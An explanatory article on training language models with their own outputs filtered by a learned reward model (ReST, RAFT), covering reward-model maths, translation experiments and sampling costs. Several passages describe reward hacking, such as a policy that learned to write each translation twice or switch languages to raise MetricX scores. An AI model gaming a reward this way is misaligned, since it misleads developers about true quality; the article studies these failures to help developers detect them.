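# When a language model can be trained on its own outputs with a learned reward model

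## What is reward-model-guided self-training, and what is it said to require?

Reward-model-guided self-training is a way of improving a language model with its own outputs. Developers first train a second model, called the reward model, on records of which answers people preferred. They then have the language model generate many answers to each of a large set of prompts, and the reward model gives every answer a numerical score. The developers discard the low-scoring answers and train the language model further on the rest, once or over several rounds.

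The method goes by several names. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) developed a version at Google, tested it on machine translation, and named it ReST in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Dong and colleagues published a closely related method, RAFT, the same year. Many practitioners say "rejection sampling", after a technique in computational statistics. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. He lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the systems whose developers relied on it.

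### A language model as a policy

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sampling a token, appending it and repeating the process yields a whole answer. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y1 | x) × π(y2 | x, y1) × π(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and y1, y2, y3 its tokens in order. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. Lambert explains in *Training Overview* that this setting is simpler than most reinforcement learning because the answer does not determine the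 next prompt and a single reward covers the whole answer. Training a policy means shifting probability from some answers to others.

A model pretrained on web text continues a prompt when a user would want a reply. In an example from Lambert's textbook, The RLHF Book, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to list loosely related items with dates. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

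The simplest kind of further training is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. They do this by minimising the loss, which is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens of each example answer. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30, so the least expected tokens add the most. Fine-tuning requires a supply of good answers, which developers can pay people to write or, in self-training, take from the model's own outputs.

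### Learning from one's own labels

Gulcehre and colleagues trace self-training to a 1965 paper by Scudder, long before large language models. In its classical form, it is a way to train classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the loop in *Self-Training*. Developers train a classifier on a small labelled set, run it on a large unlabelled set, and keep its most confident predictions. They add these "pseudo-labels" to the training data, treating them like labels supplied by people, and train again. They repeat this until no unlabelled items remain or none meets the confidence threshold.

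The results depend on which labels the classifier keeps from its own output. Amini and colleagues note that if the classifier labelled all the data in the first round, retraining would produce a classifier that performs exactly like the old one. A low confidence threshold lets in wrong labels, while a high one relies heavily on a confidence score that may be biased because it comes from a small labelled sample. Mistakes can also accumulate, because each round trains on the errors of the round before.

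Text generation needs a selector other than the model's own confidence, which is a poor guide to quality. Gulcehre and colleagues cite earlier work in which highly probable text was often not the text people preferred. In ReST and related methods, the reward model selects the outputs, so human judgement from outside the loop decides what the language model trains on. This improves on classical self-training, but errors can still compound. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, answers of that kind pass the filter, and the next version of the policy produces more of them.

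### From preferences to scores

A reward model learns from preference comparisons, each made up of a prompt, an answer that a person preferred and one that the person rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons: people often find comparing answers easier than grading them, and do it more reliably.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, derives it in a few steps. Suppose that every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is A's share of the total:

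P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Now write each strength as e^r. The score r can then be any number, positive or negative, which is convenient because a neural network outputs numbers of that sort. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the model predicts that 1/1.37, or about 73%, of judgements will favour A. It predicts an even split when the gap is zero, 88% for A when the gap is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, with the difference between two players' points giving the odds of a win. Christiano and colleagues drew that comparison in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where they fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

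Fitting works much as it does in fine-tuning. For each recorded choice, the loss is −log of the probability that the formula gives to that choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The reward model is usually a language model with one small added layer that outputs a single number after the last token of the answer.

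The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% prediction as scores of 2 and 1, and a score has no absolute meaning. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predictions for that prompt, so the comparisons alone can't show whether an answer scored 0.8 on one prompt is better than an answer scored 0.6 on another.

The formula also assumes a consistency that people's judgements may lack. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gaps add up to 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early research and remained in use. Two reasonable annotators may also disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model that fitted such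 judgements perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

### Three ways to use the score

Lambert gives a small worked example of five prompts with four answers each, all scored by a reward model:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
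| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Best-of-n uses these scores without changing the language model. When a user submits a prompt, the model generates n answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. For prompt 1, that would be answer 1. The operator has to generate n answers for every prompt.

Self-training uses the same table as a source of training data. Developers might fine-tune on the best answer to each prompt, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Or they might fine-tune on the five best answers overall, in which case prompt 3 supplies two examples and prompt 5 supplies none. Lambert notes that the second choice can favour easy prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, scores on different prompts also need not share a scale, which may be another reason for caution. Either way, most of the compute for sampling is used during training. If the fine-tuning works, a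 single answer drawn from the policy is then more likely to score highly.

In online reinforcement learning, a training program samples a batch of answers from the policy, scores them, adjusts the policy, and repeats the process many times with the adjusted policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm. This method uses bad answers as well as good ones, because the updates can make bad answers less probable, whereas simple filtering discards them.

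Gulcehre and colleagues argue for ReST by contrasting it with online training. They argue that using a stored batch of answers takes less compute, because developers can train on it repeatedly, and that developers can check the batch for problems before training. They also regard training on fixed data as less prone to exploiting errors in the reward. The contrast is not quite that sharp, because each new round of ReST draws fresh answers from the improved policy, and the more often developers resample, the closer ReST comes to online training. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, accordingly list ReST among the online methods, in a subgroup that resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

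Developers have recently also combined reinforcement learning with rejection sampling. According to Lambert, to build its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek first ran large-scale reinforcement learning, then used rejection sampling on the resulting model to create a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

### Proxy reward, true quality and distance

Training increases a proxy reward, a score that stands in for true quality, which usually means people's considered judgement. Where the two differ, training optimizes for the score. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being any more helpful.

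Researchers call this reward hacking, though they define it differently. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, under which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts it as hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. A broader usage covers any gain in proxy reward that comes from errors in the proxy and brings no matching gain in true quality. The broader sense is more useful for deciding whether to train, because it also covers a policy that has improved slightly but whose apparent progress is mostly spurious. A related term is overoptimisation, the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward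 Model Overoptimization*.

It helps to know how far training has moved a policy from its starting point. The standard measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, then average over answers drawn from the trained policy:

KL = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

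P is the trained policy and Q the starting policy, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting policy gives each of them 50% while the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the favoured answer instead went from 1% to 90%, the divergence is 3.8 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Lambert cautions in *Regularization* that the measure is not a true distance. Swapping P and Q in the first case, for example, gives 0.51 nats. The divergence does grow large, however, when training makes rare answers common. Online methods often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting one.

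### The two conditions

Gulcehre and colleagues write that ReST can be applied when "a robust reward model of human preferences is available" and developers can generate samples from the model at scale. They conclude that the method suits many language tasks, such as summarisation and turn-based dialogue, as well as generative audio and video models.

That "thus" holds only if summarisation and dialogue each have a robust reward model, a premise the paper does not supply. The experiments were all in translation, which the researchers chose partly because it already had established scoring models. The introduction requires only the ability to sample efficiently and to score the samples. Almost any writing task would meet that looser standard, since developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to any set of comparisons. Only the word "robust" restricts which tasks qualify, and the paper does not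 define it.

For self-training, a robust reward model is one whose scores still follow true quality on the answers that training makes common. A reward model is built from people's comparisons of existing answers, mostly from earlier models, but self-training then shifts probability, perhaps towards answers that used to be rare. A reward model could rank a thousand ordinary summaries perfectly and still overrate a kind of summary unlike any of them, and filtering for high scores would then select that kind. Accuracy on the old comparisons is therefore fairly weak evidence of robustness.

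"At scale" is just as ambiguous. It could refer to the number of answers per prompt, the number of prompts, or the compute needed for each sample. A conversation of many turns takes more compute to generate than one translated sentence, and it also needs something to play the user. Neither condition mentions that the starting policy must sometimes produce a good answer. Otherwise, even unlimited sampling gives the filter nothing good to keep.

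## How does the training loop work, and what did its first test show?

ReST has two nested loops. In the outer loop, which Gulcehre and colleagues call Grow, the policy generates a large batch of answers and the reward model scores them. In the inner loop, Improve, the developers fine-tune the policy on that batch several times, with a stricter filter each time. Reusing each batch saves compute.

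### The loop, step by step

The starting policy comes from ordinary supervised training. For translation, the developers fine-tune a model on sentences paired with human translations. Self-training begins once this model translates reasonably well.

In a Grow step, the developers sample many translations of each source sentence from the current policy. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 (temperature controls how random the sampling is) and found that this gave a broad range of rewards. The reward model scores each translation, and the developers store the scores and pool the samples with the original human translations.

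An Improve step begins with a threshold, τ. The filter F gives each pair of source x and translation y a weight of 1 if its reward exceeds τ, and 0 if it doesn't. The developers then adjust the policy's parameters θ to minimise

J(θ) = E[ F(x, y; τ) × L(x, y; θ) ]

Here L is the loss on one example and E is the average over the pool. The researchers tried several losses from reinforcement learning, but the plain −log(probability) loss raised the reward most. With that loss, an Improve step is just fine-tuning on the examples that pass, so a translation that barely clears the threshold counts as much as the best one in the batch.

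The developers then raise τ and fine-tune again, starting from the policy they have just trained. The thresholds in the experiments came from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Each increase leaves less data, but with higher scores. Language models quickly overfit small datasets, so the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model.

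Suppose that five translations of one sentence score 0.40, 0.58, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.91, an average of 0.69. A threshold of 0.7 keeps three of them, with an average of 0.83. A threshold of 0.8 keeps two, averaging 0.87, and 0.9 keeps only the best. At 0.95 none are kept, so the sentence drops out of training. The first real threshold has to be above the average reward of the batch, because a policy that learns to reproduce the surviving translations will then score higher on average than the policy that generated them. This argument applies only to proxy reward, not to true quality.

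Using the same threshold for every sentence can remove the harder sentences from the data. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore also tried a separate threshold for each sentence, such as keeping the top 10% of its translations. The results were similar, and making the filter stricter than that added little.

The human translations stay in the pool throughout, though they too must pass the threshold. They are meant to keep the policy from drifting away from human text and to prevent model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train repeatedly on generated text. Their influence may be small. The German–English experiment had 16 million samples at 100 per source sentence, which implies about 160,000 source sentences. If the researchers pooled everything, human translations made up about 1% of the mixture.

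### The translation experiments

The researchers ran ReST on three datasets: IWSLT 2014 (German to English), WMT 2020 (Chinese to English) and an internal Google collection called Web Domain (English to Chinese). For each source sentence, they drew 100 translations on IWSLT, 25 on WMT and 1,000 on Web Domain. The policies were small networks built only for translation, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the pattern in them is still informative.

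The reward came from Metric X, a neural network that scores a proposed translation against its source sentence. The researchers chose a version that needs no human reference translation, because metrics that use a reference favour translations that resemble it, even when it is faulty, and are bad at recognising translations that improve on it. They acknowledged that the metric is more vulnerable to reward hacking without a reference.

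Every Improve step raised the average reward on held-out sentences in all three datasets. A second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT 2014 and 0.8 on Web Domain, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the IWSLT results:

| Training | Grow steps | Improve steps | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0 | 0 | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST | 1 | 0 | 71.9 | 16 million |
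| ReST | 1 | 4 | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST | 2 | 3 | 83.1 | 32 million |
| Online RL (PPO) | – | – | 71.6 | 24 million |

(The paper lists 16 million samples for the supervised model too, although by its own definition that model learned only from the human translations.)

Training on all the samples without a filter raised the reward by only 1 point. The four filtered rounds that followed raised it by almost 6 more using the same samples. Classical self-training also depends on selecting which samples to train on.

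The online run used 50% more samples than ReST with one Grow step but scored 6 points lower. Its BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, also fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues saw this drop as a possible sign of reward hacking. They had also seen PPO quickly learn to exploit BLEU and BLEURT, a learned metric, which made its output worse.

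Unstable or poorly tuned training, rather than reward hacking, could also explain the flat reward and falling BLEU score. A policy that exploited an error in Metric X should have gained a lot of reward, but this one gained only 0.7 points over the supervised model. The result is decent evidence that ReST was easier to get working in 2023, but weak evidence that online training is more prone to reward hacking in general.

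The researchers also combined ReST with best-of-n, choosing the best of 200 translations for each sentence. After three Improve steps, the average reward reached the maximum of 1, above the score of the human reference translations. If Metric X measured true quality, this would mean that these small models translated better than the humans did.

### What human raters preferred

The improvement was more modest in human ratings. Raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a version of ReST, and rated each translation from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model by a significant margin, so training on a learned score did produce translations that people rated higher.

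The raters' ranking of the versions differed from Metric X's, though. One Grow step gave the best human ratings, even though a second step raised the reward further. People also rated a version trained with the B-VMPO loss highly, although this loss, which includes a KL penalty, earned less reward than the plain loss. A team that chose among these policies by reward would have passed over the ones people liked best. The researchers also selected by reward during training, keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest reward after each Improve step.

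Gulcehre and colleagues blame the reward model, which they argue generalises badly to text unlike its training data. They argue that this problem grows as more Grow and Improve steps move the policy away from where it started. Among translations that people had rated 3 or lower, Metric X scores varied widely, so some poor translations scored well. The researchers suspect that the metric was trained mostly on good translations. Before training, they had also run "unit tests" on the metric, using hand-made cases such as shuffled or repeated sentences. Repeating a sentence occasionally raised the score, whatever the quality of the translation.

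These explanations aren't fully consistent. If Metric X were unreliable only on poor translations, it should have become more reliable as the policy improved, yet the human and reward rankings diverged with further training. The later rounds may have selected for translations that weren't plainly bad but still differed from the good ones in the metric's training data. The published results don't show whether this happened.

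The proposed remedy, which the researchers left for future work, is to have people rate translations from the latest policy and fine-tune the reward model on those ratings between Grow steps. This would require repeated human labour, which isn't included in the two conditions for using ReST.

The researchers also judged their methods by reward and treated the reward model's generalisation as a separate issue. That is reasonable for comparing training algorithms, but it is a poor way to decide where ReST applies, because the first of the two conditions is that the reward model is robust. Translation was a favourable case because it had established metrics, and the researchers considered the one they used the most robust of its kind available. Even so, human ratings tracked the reward score for only one round of sampling.

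### RAFT and rejection sampling today

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is a simpler loop. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested a version of it on dialogue in *RAFT*. Each round takes 2,048 prompts, samples K answers to each, keeps the best answer to each prompt, and fine-tunes the policy on those answers. The rounds continue until the reward levels off. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step for each Grow step and a fixed quantile as the filter. When K is 32, the filter keeps the top 1/32 of the answers to each prompt.

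Selecting answers by their rank within each prompt helps when the reward model was trained on preference comparisons, because its scores may not be on the same scale across prompts. A global threshold could then accept every answer to one prompt and none to another, but the ranking within each prompt would stay the same. Unlike ReST, RAFT also keeps no human-written answers in the training mixture. Developers can instead subtract a KL penalty from the reward.

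The more important difference may be how often the developers resample. With K at 16 or 32, RAFT took 10 to 12 rounds to converge, each with fresh answers from the latest policy. ReST used one or two Grow steps, and people preferred the results of one. (A RAFT round is much smaller than a Grow step, so the counts are not directly comparable.)

RAFT's human evaluation can't show whether the same thing happened there. RAFT raised the average reward of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.77 to 2.29, and the main PPO baseline raised it to 2.08. Dong and colleagues then had people compare answers to 100 prompts. RAFT beat one PPO model on 66 prompts and lost on 14. It beat another by 44 to 32, a gap that could easily be chance with so few prompts. These results suggest that RAFT was competitive with PPO, but Dong and colleagues reported no human comparison with the starting model,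 so the evaluation didn't measure how much of the rise in reward was a rise in true quality.

ReST and RAFT both finish sampling and scoring before fine-tuning starts, so developers can sort the answers by score and read the best ones before any of them affect the policy. If the highest-scoring translations repeat everything, developers can fix the reward and filter again without generating new samples. With PPO, the policy has usually already learned from an odd pattern by the time a developer spots it. Dong and colleagues recommend reading the filtered data when setting the temperature, because their model could produce strings of random symbols when the temperature was too high. Separating the steps also saves memory, since RAFT can load one model at a time, while PPO typically needs four.

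Inspection is limited because 16 million translations are too many to read, and a reader of a small sample will catch only errors that are easy to recognize. Gulcehre and colleagues had both the stored batches and the unit tests, but the human and reward rankings still differed.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning today generally resembles RAFT more than full ReST. Developers often run a single round, as one of several training stages. The answers may also come from a stronger model, which makes the process distillation rather than self-training. In an early test by Dong and colleagues, a small model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, reached a reward of 0.74 when it learned from the LLaMA model's best answers, compared with 0.21 when it learned from its own.

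How this compares with online training seems to depend on the task. On reasoning problems, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RAFT competitive with PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO is a newer online method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. ReST-EM, a later version of ReST for mathematics and code, also works on problems whose answers a program can check.

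In translation, online training now has the advantage, at least in one direct test. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained a multilingual model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, in two ways with the same reward. One version sampled 32 translations of each sentence and fine-tuned on the best. The other used GRPO. The table gives averages over 1,414 language directions, with higher scores better in every column (MetricX scores are negative because they count errors):

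| | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Fine-tuned on best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| Online training (GRPO) | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

Fine-tuning on the best samples achieved most of online training's gain in spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works across languages, but only about a third of its gain in each of the two learned metrics. MetricX was part of the reward, so its scores deserve the least weight. Online training also kept drawing new samples as the policy improved, and more rounds of fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap. Still, this is roughly the reverse of the 2023 result, where online training did worse than ReST and lowered BLEU.

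### Learned metrics as rewards in 2025 and 2026

Several recent translation systems use learned metrics as rewards, mostly in online training. Like ReST, they test whether the reward stays accurate as the policy changes, which is necessary whichever training algorithm is used.

When Liu and colleagues used MetricX as the only reward, the share of the policy's translations in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX scores how well a translation matches the meaning of the source, but it cannot reliably detect whether the translation is in the language the user asked for.

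In a preliminary run, a very small Qwen model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also score a translation against a human reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation. The researchers concluded that the metric was treating the second copy as the reference, which the first copy matched. The same weakness may explain why repetition sometimes raised scores in the 2023 unit tests, though those tests used an earlier version of the metric.

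Liu and colleagues added two further checks to the reward. A language identifier gives the minimum score to any translation in the wrong language. A word aligner, which matches words in the source to words in the translation, penalises missing and added content. With the language check alone, translations in the wrong language fell to 4%, but the policy padded its translations. For translation out of the main test languages, xCOMET rose while spBLEU fell from 15.7 to 12.4. With both checks, spBLEU rose to 18.1.

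Liu and colleagues then asked people to compare the new model's translations with those of the model it started from. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the new model's translation in 42% of cases and the old model's in 24%, and called the other 34% ties. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. So the patched reward produced gains that people could see in the only two language pairs they checked.

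Other developers have also stopped relying on one learned metric. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, describes a reward that is half MetricX and half ChrF++, a measure of overlap with a human reference, along with a KL penalty. In *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2025) combined the learned metric XCOMET with scores from a large language model judge. The team also rewarded correct terminology and penalized repetition, which it had seen late in training. For a later model, *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit separately.

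*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes one of the more elaborate recipes. The team first fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on human and synthetic translations. For the synthetic data, they sampled 128 translations per source text from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used MetricX to select the best. They then trained the models online with five rewards: a model that marks individual errors, overlap with a reference translation, a judge of whether the text sounds native, a general-purpose reward model, and MetricX. This version of MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, on a scale that matches professional translators' error ratings, so its scores have an absolute meaning that scores from preference comparisons lack.

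The largest model's average MetricX error fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and all 55 language pairs improved. COMET22, which was not used as a reward, improved too. Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs. They found the new model better than Gemma 3 in seven, about level in the two with German as the target language, and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. From English to German, MetricX error fell by about a quarter, from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators, working on a different test set, scored the two models almost the same.

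The human evaluation results support the recipe as a whole, but they can't show how much the rewards contributed, because *TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives no human comparison between the model before and after online training. Some of the improvement surely came from the fine-tuning data, which included translations by Gemini. A paper on Direct Quality Optimization in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* gives more direct support for learned rewards. The method uses a learned quality metric in place of human preferences, and the paper reports gains in human evaluation as well as on automatic metrics.

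The clearest warning came from the same conference, WMT25, whose organisers ranked dozens of systems with automatic metrics and then had people evaluate a selection. Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on the metrics in every language pair but one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which reported the automatic ranking, had already cautioned that the results might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidate translations. In the human evaluation, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, and Tencent's fell well below its automatic rank in several languages.

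Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training signal may explain why the Tencent model dropped in the human ranking. Tencent used XCOMET and a judge model with a particular style of prompt as rewards in training. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and other judge models with the same style of prompt. Other systems that used metrics in training or selection also dropped in the human ranking. No one has retrained the Tencent model without those rewards, so the explanation is still a plausible guess.

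It was still a strong system. Human raters put it in the leading group for English to Italian and English to Korean, and it was the best of the smaller, open entries in ten language pairs. But the automatic ranking did not show where it was weak. From English to Japanese, it ranked first on the metrics but around eighth to twelfth with human raters. From English to Egyptian Arabic, it again ranked first on the metrics, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. The organisers noticed that systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that quality metrics would probably miss because they typically don't take the target language into account. Liu and colleagues found a similar flaw in MetricX. A reward model can therefore be good enough for one language pair and useless for another, so developers need human ratings for each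 language they intend to train on.

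## How much sampling does it take, and what must the starting model already do?

Gulcehre and colleagues give no number for their second condition, the ability to generate samples at scale. The compute needed for a given number of samples is easy to estimate and usually manageable. The number of samples a task needs is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often the starting policy already produces a good answer and how well the reward model can recognise one.

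### The cost of one round

A round with 100,000 prompts, 64 answers per prompt and 500 tokens per answer produces 6.4 million answers, or 3.2 billion tokens. In this example, the policy and the reward model have 8 billion parameters each. By the usual approximation, which *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) applies to reinforcement learning, running a model takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters adds 4.

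| Step | Tokens | Operations per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating all answers | 3.2 billion | 16 billion | 5.1 × 10^19 |
| Scoring all answers | 3.2 billion | 16 billion | 5.1 × 10^19 |
| Training on the best answer per prompt | 50 million | 48 billion | 2.4 × 10^18 |

Generating and scoring the answers together take about 10^20 operations, about 40 times as many as training. This estimate leaves out the prompts, which are often short. The ratio depends on how many answers the developers keep, and falls to about 7 if they train on the best tenth of the answers instead of the single best.

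An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so one chip at full speed would finish the round in a little over a day. Real runs are slower, particularly during generation. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains that a model has to read its weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed often limits how fast it generates. Training uses the chip more efficiently because it processes many tokens at once. Counting operations therefore understates how long sampling takes.

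### What developers spend in practice

Many recent developers draw fewer than 64 answers per prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open NVIDIA model, describes online training on 128 prompts at a time with 16 answers to each, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses 16. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses 16 for reasoning and instruction following but 64 for programming. *C2* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the best of 8 answers to test a new reward model. ReST's 25 to 1,000 translations per sentence look high by comparison, but online training samples new answers after every few updates, so its total grows over the run.

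Extra samples bring diminishing returns even when the scores are perfect. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of n grows no faster than √(2 log n), a standard result used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Going from 16 samples to 64 takes four times as much sampling and raises this bound by about 22%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 5 and 64 answers per prompt on school mathematics problems. The model learned more from each problem with 64 answers, but early in training it improved more per unit of compute with 5. On hard problems, too, using the compute for more batches with fewer answers each seemed better.

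Sampling still takes most of the compute in online training. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating answers took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training. Those answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the chips that did the training were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for them. The ordinary chat version wrote much shorter answers, but generation used 4.7 times as much energy as the reinforcement-learning updates. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), generation took about 5 times as much compute as training for the larger reasoning model and 14 times as much for the smaller one.

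Training a model on its own outputs can be the largest item in a small team's compute budget. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement-learning stage and 327 for all the other training stages combined. A few very long answers held up each batch. The average answer was about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the 16,384-token limit.

These figures come mostly from tasks where a program checks the answer using almost no compute. A learned reward model needs more, and the amount is growing because many newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes scoring as a third heavy use of chips, alongside generation and training. The reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano has 235 billion parameters and compares two answers at a time. Comparing every pair among 16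 answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so the developers arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes 16. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a return to comparing every pair for a later model, to get a cleaner signal.

ReST needs less sampling because it reuses each batch of answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in online training the policy changes with every update, so developers have to keep generating new answers.

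Sampling is still practical for an organisation that can train a large model. The reasoning and chat versions of Olmo 3 share most of their training, including a first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples. According to Morrison and colleagues' figures for the 32-billion-parameter models, the later stages specific to the reasoning version used about 6.5% as much energy as that shared training, and those specific to the chat version used 0.4%. But those figures cover only the final runs. Experiments and failed attempts used over 90% of the reinforcement learning compute, so a developer will need much more compute than one successful round uses.

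### Good answers must already occur

Filtering can only keep what the policy produces. If a good answer has probability p on each draw, the chance that n independent draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Probability of a good answer | 16 samples | 64 samples | 300 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 95% | 299 |
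| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

When p is 1%, 64 samples will all be wrong more than half the time. Raising the number to 300 would bring the example round to about 5 × 10^20 operations, which is still feasible. But each further tenfold drop in p multiplies the compute needed by ten, and p can be extremely small. An answer that requires 20 correct choices in a row, each with probability one half, turns up about once in a million samples.

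Theoretical results support this. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-n succeeds when the starting model gives enough probability to the answers of a good target policy, and that without this coverage it fails for some rewards. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that in the worst case, when the reward depends only on the finished answer, any training method may need exponentially many scored answers to improve much on the starting model. Researchers disagree about how closely real training resembles this worst case. Some have found that reinforcement learning mainly increases how often a model gives good answers it could already produce, while others argue that it adds new abilities.

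The programming stage in *Rufus-Air* looks more like the first. Training raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt by 7.3 points, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 2.3 points. So the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve in a few tries.

An average value of p can also hide large differences between prompts. The *Rufus-Air* developers had their model attempt each search question in a set eight times. It failed all eight attempts on 15.5% of the questions and passed all eight on 31.4%. In online training, a model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from either group. The developers kept only questions that the model got right one to three times out of eight. This filter and an earlier one, which removed questions the model could answer without searching, reduced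 the pool from 36,614 to about 2,200.

A model that fails every attempt in a small test may still be able to produce good answers. In the programming stage, the developers kept problems that the model had failed in four trial attempts, because the full run would draw 64. This was sensible because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails four times in a row 81% of the time, but succeeds at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time.

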